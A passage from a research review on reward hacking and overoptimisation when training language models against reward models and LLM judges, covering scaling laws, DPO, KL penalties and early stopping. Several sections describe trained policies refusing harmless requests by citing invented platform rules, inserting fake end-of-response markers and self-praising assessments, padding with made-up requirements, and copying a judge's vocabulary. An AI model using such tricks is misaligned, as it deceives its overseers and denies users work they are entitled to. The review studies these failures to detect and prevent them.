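Each range covers different graders within one experiment, so its width shows how much the choice of a particular grader mattered. In mathematics, the reward models span 6.3 points and the prompted judges span 6.2, nearly as much as the 7.4 points between Skywork and the trained judge.

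Response length is the easiest missing measurement to add, since it requires only counting tokens. Length-adjusted win rates are a poor substitute because they estimate how the evaluator would have chosen at equal length, but don't show how long the responses were. On variety, Wei and colleagues found that the randomness of the policy's next-token choices roughly doubled during training with the judge. They give no matching figure for the reward model, and random word choices can produce many versions of the same idea.

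The most important omission is a comparison of how the two kinds of grader affect refusals. The harmlessness ratings that Lee and colleagues collected don't provide one, because they compared AI labels with human labels, and the policy was trained with a reward model in both cases. There is some reason to expect the graders to affect refusals differently. On the safety questions in RewardBench, Skywork-Reward identified the better response 93.0% of the time and the checklist judge 71.4%. The checklist's developers warn that their method does not replace safety training. A policy trained on checklists could become more willing to help with harmful requests, and none of the five tests in the checklist experiment was designed to detect that change.

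## When the score rises and quality falls

Most of the comparisons so far measured each policy only once, at the end of training, so they cannot show whether quality was still improving or had already begun to fall.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an exact sign of overoptimisation. Between an earlier and a later point in training,

Ĵ(later) > Ĵ(earlier) and J(later) < J(earlier)

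where Ĵ is the policy's average score from the training grader and J is its average quality, which experiments estimate with a gold evaluator. Some researchers also use the word when quality merely stops improving.

Reward hacking is a broader term that also covers cases where the score rises without a fall in quality. In a case Wahi describes, an automatic revision of a prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's vocabulary, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

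### Selecting for the grader's errors

A noisy grader does not by itself cause overoptimisation. Suppose the quality of a policy's responses has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the grader adds an independent random error with the same standard deviation to each response. A response with a very high score is probably good, but its error is probably positive too, so best-of-n selection favours both high quality and positive error.

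| Responses sampled | Average score of the chosen response | Its average quality | Its average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for normally distributed quality and error. If both average zero, the expected quality of a response with score s is

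s · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

Here the variances are equal, so half of any score is error. Quality keeps rising, but by less than the scores do.

For quality to fall, the grader must overrate some responses so much that they outscore better ones. Wahi constructs an example with five possible responses:

| Response | Probability | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
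| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

This grader ranks the three common responses correctly. Given a random pair of different responses, it picks the better one 94% of the time. Its serious mistakes concern D and E, which rarely appear in a small sample but dominate a large one.

| Responses sampled | Average score of the chosen response | Its average quality |
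|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Quality peaks at eight samples. With 1,000, the selection returns E 99% of the time.

Bias also differs from overoptimisation because it is a property of the grader, not of a training run. A constant added to every score, for instance, is a harmless bias. In another of Wahi's examples, the grader overrates A, the most common response, and gives it the highest score. Choosing the higher-scoring of just two responses then lowers average quality from 0.31 to 0.18, so no amount of selection helps. A preference for longer answers can help at first, by improving answers that are too short, and later do harm by producing padding.

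Reinforcement learning adds to the problem by moving the policy towards responses that were rare in the grader's training data. For these responses, superficial signs of quality can dominate the score, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

A policy may also do well on its training prompts and badly on new ones. Researchers can distinguish this from overoptimisation by scoring the responses to new prompts with both the training grader and the gold evaluator. If both scores are low, the policy has probably failed to generalise. If only the gold score is low, the policy has learned something that earns high scores from the grader on new prompts too. Wahi therefore treats new prompts and new evaluators as separate tests.

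### The first measured law

Tracking quality throughout training with human raters is expensive because it requires many labels at many points. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models. The policies' gold scores rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

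They measured how far a policy had moved from the starting model by d = √KL. For best-of-n, a formula gives the divergence without any measurement: KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward R, measured relative to the starting model, fitted a different curve for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, β is a fitted coefficient, not the strength of a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α and the slope of the training score to noise, and the β term mainly to the reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses.

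For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the reward is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. These numbers only illustrate the formula, since a distance of 5 would require about 200 billion samples per prompt. The largest experiment used 60,000, which gives a distance of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula using data only up to 1,000 samples, so the larger experiment tested its predictions beyond that range.

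For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, which gives the following results:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

The coefficients for one method can't be used in the formula for another. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reward in the reinforcement learning formula peaks at a distance of about d = 8,100. With β = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold very close to the starting model.

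Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so KL is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods have optimised a policy. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal training scores, the gold scores were much closer, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

As the reward models grew, β fell smoothly for both methods. For reinforcement learning, the same value of α fitted reward models of every size. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example above would move the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raise the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

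More data also helped, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion parameters, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

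Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of data more precisely with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. In their theory, the possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the maximum divergence the developer allows. Once K passes log M, further movement cannot bring more improvement, because the comparisons contain too little information about which responses are best.

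The highest gold reward in the experiments grew roughly as √log M, which increases by a factor of only 1.4 when M rises from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as √log M, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

Both experiments used a gold reward model's scores in place of human preferences, so neither measures that model's own errors. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy. The exact coefficients should not be applied to a new training run.

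### Overoptimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but quality can still rise and then fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

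For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the starting model. Policies with weak penalties often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates peak than that they follow the logarithmic formula.

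The cause in DPO is that training compares only the responses in the dataset, which leaves the probability of other responses largely undetermined. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the cause is that the policy writes new responses and a reward model misjudges them. Suppose a DPO dataset contains two responses that the starting model writes equally often, and labellers prefer each half the time. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy gives the two equal probabilities, whether that is 50% each or 1% each with the other 98% on a response that nobody has compared. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

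DPO training is hard to monitor from its own statistics. For models of a given size, neither the loss nor how accurately the policy ranked preference pairs reliably predicted its win rate. GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge of quality, so part of the measured win-rate curve may reflect its preferences.

### A legal model trained on citations, jargon and length

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, provide a recent example with a hand-written grader. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was

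1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

They standardized each feature using the starting model's mean and standard deviation, then clipped the result to between −3 and 3. The reward did not come from a reward model or judge, and it did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

During training, the average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The model had to put its answer at the end of a response of at most 256 tokens. The reward favored longer responses up to about 308 words, more than would fit within that limit. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so many answers may have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk did not repeat the test with a higher limit, so they cannot say whether the model had also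 learned to avoid answering.

How much quality appears to fall depends on how it is measured. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score that gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, and it stayed near zero throughout training. The test results show why, since 50% correct and 40% wrong gives 0.10, while 7.2% correct and 3.7% wrong gives about 0.03. By this measure quality barely changed, but a user who needed an answer would have found the model almost useless at 7.2% correct.

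The run does not show the initial improvement that Gao and colleagues observed. Accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 44.0% at step 30 and 33.3% at step 45, while the training reward rose. No accuracy curve has been published for the rest of the 476 steps, and the experiment used only one random seed. A reward based so completely on surface features is also more likely to fail than a good learned grader.

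### The limits of a KL penalty

Sahoo and Shenk used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02, and it did not prevent the collapse. Wahi gives a bound on how much protection staying close to the starting model provides. If quality and score both lie between 0 and 1, training can widen the gap between their averages by at most 2√(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the trained and starting models. A KL of 0.02 limits the increase to 0.2. A KL of 2 gives a limit of 2, which is no restriction because the gap can never change by more than that.

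A penalty also cannot correct a wrong ranking. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows this using the formula for the optimal policy. If the starting model writes a good response and a bad one equally often and the grader scores the bad one higher, a stronger penalty brings their probabilities closer together but never makes the good response more likely than the bad one.

Gao and colleagues found that, for a given distance moved by the policy, the penalty raised the training score without measurably improving the gold score. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, so it had the same effect on quality as early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar failure with a judge, where reward hacking persisted at every penalty strength from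 0.001 to 0.1.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can work when the grader's extreme errors are sufficiently rare (a light-tailed distribution) and can fail when they are more common (a heavy-tailed one). Suppose the starting model writes a response once in a million times, and the grader scores it 10,000 points too high. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds about 10 points to the average reward but only 0.006 to the KL divergence. Average quality hardly changes, because 99.9% of responses are the same as before. The reward models examined in the paper seemed to have light-tailed errors, so this failure is a risk with other possible graders, not an explanation of the declines above.

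A strong penalty can also prevent useful learning. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training was already making the policy exploit the grader less often. Raising the penalty coefficient to 0.3 held the policy closer to the starting model, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes steering training towards solutions where small changes in the policy's parameters have little effect on the reward. It argues that reward models are more accurate there, and reports better results than with a KL penalty in several experiments. Some of the evidence is win rates judged by a GPT model, so human ratings or an unrelated evaluator would strengthen it.

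### Early stopping without a gold evaluator

Early stopping means ending training, or returning to an earlier version of the policy, before quality has fallen far. Developers cannot identify that point from the training score because it often keeps rising after quality peaks. Even when the score levels off, quality may have started falling long before. Developers therefore need other evidence of quality, such as human ratings of sample outputs from each saved version. If they use these ratings repeatedly to choose when to stop, they also need a fresh set for the final evaluation.

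Scores on task tests may also help detect overoptimisation. *EvalStop* (2026) monitors these scores during training and stops runs that appear to be overoptimising. In simulations, 98% of the runs it stopped were overoptimising, and it wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Simpler rules, such as stopping at a fixed point, either stopped many healthy runs or missed many overoptimising ones. The method has not been tested on real training records, and it depends on tests that measure the qualities the developer cares about.

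*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead uses an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training. With Llama 2 7B, this produced better policies than a standard reward model with a KL penalty, according to GPT-4. The detector removes the need for gold scores during training, but checking the detector still requires an independent evaluator.

Developers without such evidence can stop training cautiously. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a pessimistic stopping rule in simulated environments. The rule can stop training too soon and lose some of the available reward, although it tends to help more when overoptimisation is severe. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify adding about 2.3 to the budget. A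 developer would still need gold measurements to set the initial budget.

Early stopping can recover only the best policy that training has already produced. To go further, developers need a better grader, such as one retrained on fresh labels of the policy's current responses. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that dividing the same total distance d among k successive reward models would add βd log k to the gold reward. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 7.4, a single reward model produces no net gain, while four would produce a gain of about 5.1. This prediction, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that every new reward model has the same coefficients and that the distances can be summed.

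## What policies learn when a language model is the judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a March 2026 study from Meta and Yale University, tested whether a judge that reasons before giving a score is harder to exploit than one that answers at once. The researchers trained the same policies with both kinds of judge, and the gold evaluator gave much higher scores to the policies trained with reasoning judges. When the researchers read the responses, they found that these policies earned their scores by misleading the evaluator.

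### Training the judges

The gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict the scores. Both kinds of judge learned from the same evaluator, which makes the comparison between them fairer.

The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters because of their cost, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its score. This kind of imitation is called distillation. They then trained with GRPO, where the reward for predicting a score of ŝ when the gold score was s was

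1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

A prediction 3 points off earned 0.89, one 9 points off earned 0, and an invalid score earned −1. This stage mainly fixed formatting errors, such as endless repetition, which fell from 5–10% of outputs to less than 1%.

The Meta and Yale team used the judges to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, all of which could already follow instructions. It trained each policy with GRPO on about 117,000 new prompts for up to 1,200 steps, using the judge's expected score as the reward. A full run took about 120 hours. Periodically during training, the judge and gpt-oss-120b both scored the policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

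The judges' instructions already included a defence against manipulation, because policies in early tests had written text designed to win high scores. The researchers marked where each response began and ended, and told the judges to treat any response written to manipulate the score as very poor.

### Scores under non-reasoning judges

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. By then their gold scores had fallen far below their peak. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with reward models. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but every policy was still hacking the reward by the end of training. A KL penalty did not prevent the hacking.

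Rubrics did not prevent it either. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each prompt and gave it to the 14-billion-parameter judge while training both the judge and the policies. The judge's agreement with the gold evaluator rose from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The policies trained with this judge still received high scores from it and low scores from gpt-oss-120b.

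The judge in that experiment may have applied the rubrics badly, but even a judge that applies a rubric well can reward worse answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a policy on medical prompts with a strong judge, then compared its responses with the starting model's. Frontier models chose the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the starting model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The rubrics evidently left out something that affected how the same class of judge compared whole responses. Confirming that the trained policy's answers were worse would require human ratings.

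### The late rise under reasoning judges

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the policies' gold scores rose throughout training, slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps and then much faster. From these scores alone, one could reasonably conclude that reasoning had solved the problem.

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge learned to refuse requests by claiming that they broke a platform rule. It wrote out the rule, which it had invented to forbid exactly what the user had asked for. After the refusal, it added text suggesting that the response had ended, followed by what looked like an assessment praising the refusal. The researchers found this strategy consistently in more than 100 responses they inspected.

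In one case, a user made a harmless request for an essay of at least 350 words about which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, citing an invented rule. In its reasoning, the judge, gpt-oss-120b, treated the rule as real, considered the refusal correct, found nothing adversarial in the response and gave it 9 out of 9.

A response that cites a false rule to justify a refusal can fool a judge because some requests should be refused. Whether a refusal is correct can depend on facts outside the response, such as what the platform allows. A judge that accepts the response's false account of those facts can reason carefully and still reach the wrong verdict, and more reasoning will not help unless the judge questions that account.

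This run did not meet the formal definition of overoptimisation because the gold score never fell. But the gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, had become a poor measure of quality. The researchers had kept it out of the policy's training, but they had trained the judge on its scores and reasoning. The judge could have inherited its weaknesses, so that responses that fooled the judge would also fool the gold evaluator.

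The Meta and Yale team varied the format, content and structure of the evaluator's prompt and added rules aimed at this strategy. gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it, although OpenAI had trained the model with attacks of this kind in mind.

### High scores on Arena-Hard

One might expect a benchmark with a different judge to expose the refusals. Arena-Hard-V2 has 250 creative writing prompts and 500 hard prompts on subjects such as programming and mathematics. GPT-4.1 was again the evaluator, and the fixed opponent was Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for the hard prompts. The scores below are win rates adjusted for style.

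| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The policy that had learned to refuse scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1. Nemotron, a version of Llama 3.1 with almost nine times as many parameters, scored 36.4%. A gap that large in favour of the smaller model should have been reason enough to read the responses.

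Because the strategy worked on GPT-4.1, a weakness specific to gpt-oss-120b is a less likely explanation. GPT-4.1 had supplied neither labels nor reasoning for the training judge, and it compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. But the result depended on the starting policy. The policies based on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored lower on Arena-Hard, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how often to expect it.

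### Pairwise judges and invented requirements

The second Llama policy in the table was trained with a Qwen3-8B reasoning judge that compared responses in pairs. Each response's reward was the share of the other responses in its group that it beat. Training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge, so the Meta and Yale team ran this test only with Llama. A non-reasoning pairwise judge again led to severe reward hacking, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge scored well when gpt-oss-120b evaluated it.

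This policy used a different strategy, answering the request but also restating it with extra requirements that its own answer met. It also added text suggesting that the input had ended, and it repeatedly praised its own answer. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's and mark down the other response for not meeting them. Pairwise grading makes this strategy especially useful, because a policy can win by making the other response look worse.

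Adjusting for style did not remove the advantage. It lowered the policy's win rate from 99.2% to 90.8% on creative writing and from 97.2% to 86.2% on hard prompts, still about level with o3. The adjustment corrects for superficial features of a response, so it cannot be expected to catch false statements about what the user requested.

### What the reasoning judges learned from the gold evaluator

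Reasoning alone did not produce the rise in gold scores. The Meta and Yale team trained some reasoning judges with GRPO only, using gpt-oss-120b's scores but not its reasoning. The team also varied how much reasoning the judges learned to write.

| Qwen3-8B reasoning judge | Average length of reasoning, in tokens | Agreement with gold evaluator | Gold scores of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, high effort | 982 | 89.3 | Kept rising |
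| Distilled, medium effort | 200 | 86.0 | Better than with low effort, but below high effort on average |
| Distilled, low effort | 43 | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking |
| GRPO only | – | 86.0 | Reward hacking, as with non-reasoning judges |

The 4-billion-parameter judge gives the clearest evidence for the effect of distillation. Distillation raised its agreement with the gold evaluator only slightly, from 85.1 to 85.9, but gold scores fell for policies trained with the undistilled judge and kept rising for those trained with the distilled one. The effort comparison is less well controlled, because the low-effort judge had about 125,000 training examples and the others had about 165,000.

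The researchers conclude that access to the gold evaluator's reasoning is essential to an effective judge, and suggest that detailed supervision of the reasoning process helps. Another possible reason is that a judge that imitates the evaluator's reasoning also imitates its mistakes. The policy would then be trained against a close copy of the evaluator, and exploits that worked on the judge would also work on the evaluator. Because both explanations predict higher gold scores, human ratings of the policies at several points in training could help separate them, especially ratings from before the sharp climb, when some of the improvement may have been real.

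Small or untrained judges did not produce the same rise. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a higher peak gold score than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but their gold scores then declined. When Qwen3-4B was used as a reasoning judge without further training, the scores it gave the policies rose quickly, but their gold scores improved little.

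### Which exploit a policy finds first

Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has produced it and the judge has rewarded it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction. They define an exploit's exposure as the number of rewarded examples expected in each training step:

exposure = N · p · f

An exploit's exposure is N × p × f, where N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of responses in which the policy uses the exploit, and f is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 responses per step, an exploit that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. An exploit produced 0.3% of the time and accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. Under this formula, the policy should exploit the first weakness sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable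 to the second.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, using judges that compared each answer with a reference. They studied 14 kinds of exploit, including stray symbols, unsupported claims that the answer was correct, fake system messages and instructions to the grader. Before reinforcement learning, they replaced a controlled share of the policy's own correct answers with exploits and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting mix.

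The policy began exploiting its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the exploit with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The exploit that the judge accepted most often came first in 6 of them, and the one that the policy produced most often came first in 2. In six further runs, exploits made up only 3–3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and exposure again predicted the first exploit every time.

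All of the exploitation happened on hard problems, and GRPO's advantages offer a reason. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response has an advantage of

√[7(1 − q) / (8q)]

An exploit's advantage is 2.47 when it is the only one of the eight responses that the judge accepts, but 0.54 when the judge accepts six. Training therefore pushes the policy much harder towards an exploit on problems it can rarely solve without one.

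The formula predicts the order of exploits better than it predicts whether any will appear. Before the special fine-tuning, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses used one of the 14 kinds of exploit, and three control runs without the added exploits showed no exploitation in 300 steps. In several other runs, the policy later switched from its first exploit to one the judge accepted more often. The sharp climb in the Meta and Yale runs could have a similar cause, if the policies at first used the successful strategy too rarely for training to reinforce it. Testing this would require counting how often earlier versions of those policies used the strategy.

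Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add known biases to a rubric judge. This lets them identify when exploitation begins and compare how easily policies discover and exploit each bias.

### Plausible wrong solutions

A policy can also exploit a judge without producing strange text. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K school mathematics problems. Each judge received the problem and the proposed solution, but no reference answer, and classified the final answer as correct or incorrect. The reward came from the probabilities the judge assigned to "yes" and "no". The results below are for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, with each judge's acceptance threshold set so that it initially accepted 80% of correct solutions.

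| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted before training | Wrong solutions accepted at steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy on new problems, before training and at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

Larger judges in this family were fooled less, but none of them made the policy more accurate by the end. Wang also trained policies with true correctness as the reward. This raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points, but the smaller policy showed no clear gain and stayed near 32%. Using a judge as the reward therefore accounts for the smaller policy's fall to 9% with the weakest judge in the table, but not for its lack of improvement.

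The accepted solutions were mostly fluent and contained ordinary errors. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one in which the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. These judges gave their verdicts without writing out their reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether a reasoning judge would have caught the mistake.

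These solutions may differ from the exploits that Lyu and colleagues studied because the judges were given different information. When a judge can compare 31 with a reference answer of 41, a policy has to disrupt that comparison to get 31 accepted. Without a reference answer, the judge may accept 31 because the working looks right. Wang's policies also had not been fine-tuned on exploits, which makes unusual exploits less likely to appear.

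### Copying the judge's vocabulary

An automatic system can learn to exploit a judge even if no model's parameters change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that repeatedly rewrote the prompt of an AI agent that reviewed documents. A judge compared the agent's explanations with those written by human reviewers. The judge favoured certain standard terms and sometimes failed a correct explanation for lacking an expected phrase.

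The optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage containing the judge's preferred terms. This raised the pass rate to the 80.0% mentioned earlier without making the agent more precise. The optimiser had not been given the judge's preferences. It kept changes that raised the score, and adding those terms was easier than finding defects more accurately.

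Wahi also tried to improve a different judge, which scored the quality of software. Over four rounds of changes to its rubric and instructions, its exact agreement with the reference scores never rose above the initial 46.3%, and ended at 42.6%. Asking it to write its reasons before its scores then raised agreement to 51.9%. This is some evidence that reasoning can help a judge, but the test measured only agreement on fixed examples. Engineers had provided the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 projects, and a model calibrated on their scores had provided the rest.

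These are reports from a working system, not controlled experiments. Each pass rate came from a single run, every model belonged to one family, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. The vocabulary case is good evidence that such an exploit can occur, but the exact size of the jump is unreliable.

### Differences from scalar reward models

Policies trained against judges have exploited them through claims about the response, the framing of the task and statements to the grader, while the best-documented exploits of scalar reward models involve length and formatting. A plausible reason for the difference is that a judge follows instructions and reads the response as part of its input, so it can mistake a sentence in the response for an instruction or a fact about the task. A scalar reward model scores a response using features associated with preferred responses in its training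 data, rather than by following instructions.

The experiments support only part of this contrast.

| What the policy exploits | Evidence for judges | Evidence for scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer responses after training with rubrics | Longer responses after training on several datasets |
| Convincing but wrong content | Mathematics policies that learned to write it | Tests on fixed responses, where style often outweighed correctness |
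| Agreement with the user | Tests on fixed responses | Tests on fixed responses |
| Invented rules, added requirements and self-praise | Policies that learned to write them | No direct test in these experiments |
| The grader's preferred vocabulary | An optimised prompt | No direct test in these experiments |

Training with a language model judge can make responses longer, just as training with a reward model can. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that responses grew longer in the rubric-based training described above. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and longer responses tended to satisfy more of them. Criteria that reward the absence of something showed no such relationship with length.

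*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language-model judges for the same biases, including length, vagueness and flattery. Both departed from human preferences. About 75–85% of the time, the judges favoured responses that flattered or agreed with the user, compared with about 50% for people. All four reward models were trained on versions of the Skywork data, so the results may not apply to those trained on other preferences.

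Scalar reward models may also be vulnerable to claims and framing. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests them for biases toward authority and assertiveness, as well as length, emoji and formatting. The Skywork data includes pairs in which refusals of harmful requests rank higher, so reward models trained on it might also give a higher score to a response that invents a rule making a harmless request look forbidden.

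The amount of training may also explain the contrast. The Llama policy's gold score began to climb sharply only after hundreds of steps, so shorter runs might have ended before the policy learned to invent rules. Policies trained for as long against a scalar reward model might also develop more elaborate exploits.

The matched design described earlier, which trains a scalar reward model and a judge on the same labels, would test this directly if one policy were trained against each grader for the same number of steps. Researchers could then have each grader score the exploits that the other grader's policy learned. If the reward model also gave high scores to invented rules, the weakness would not be specific to judges. Otherwise, the reward model could help detect policies that have learned to mislead a judge.

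## Whether a more accurate grader trains a better model

Developers often choose a grader by its accuracy on a fixed set of responses, because that test is quick and training a policy is slow. Their choice relies on an argument with three premises:

- A stronger model judges fixed responses more accurately.
- It remains more accurate on the new responses that the policy writes during training.
- More accurate rankings produce more useful gradients, which set the direction and size of each update to the policy.

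If all three claims are true, the stronger judge should train the better policy. Experiments mostly support the claim about fixed responses, but the judge that grades those responses more accurately often doesn't train the better policy.

### Accuracy on fixed responses

Stronger models tend to match human preference labels more often, though the margin can be modest. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of judges on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters chose the preferred response in 72.8% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning in 79.9%. Newer models do not always score higher. On PPE-Preference, another preference set, Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.7% and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 69.8%.

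A single figure for agreement can also overstate how well a grader compares responses to the same prompt, which is what matters in training. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. Much of the agreement was about which prompts tend to get good responses, and GRPO discards that information when it subtracts the group's average. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have made.

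### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges in training

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested this question on creative writing. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, their gold evaluator, to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label more pairs and trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels.

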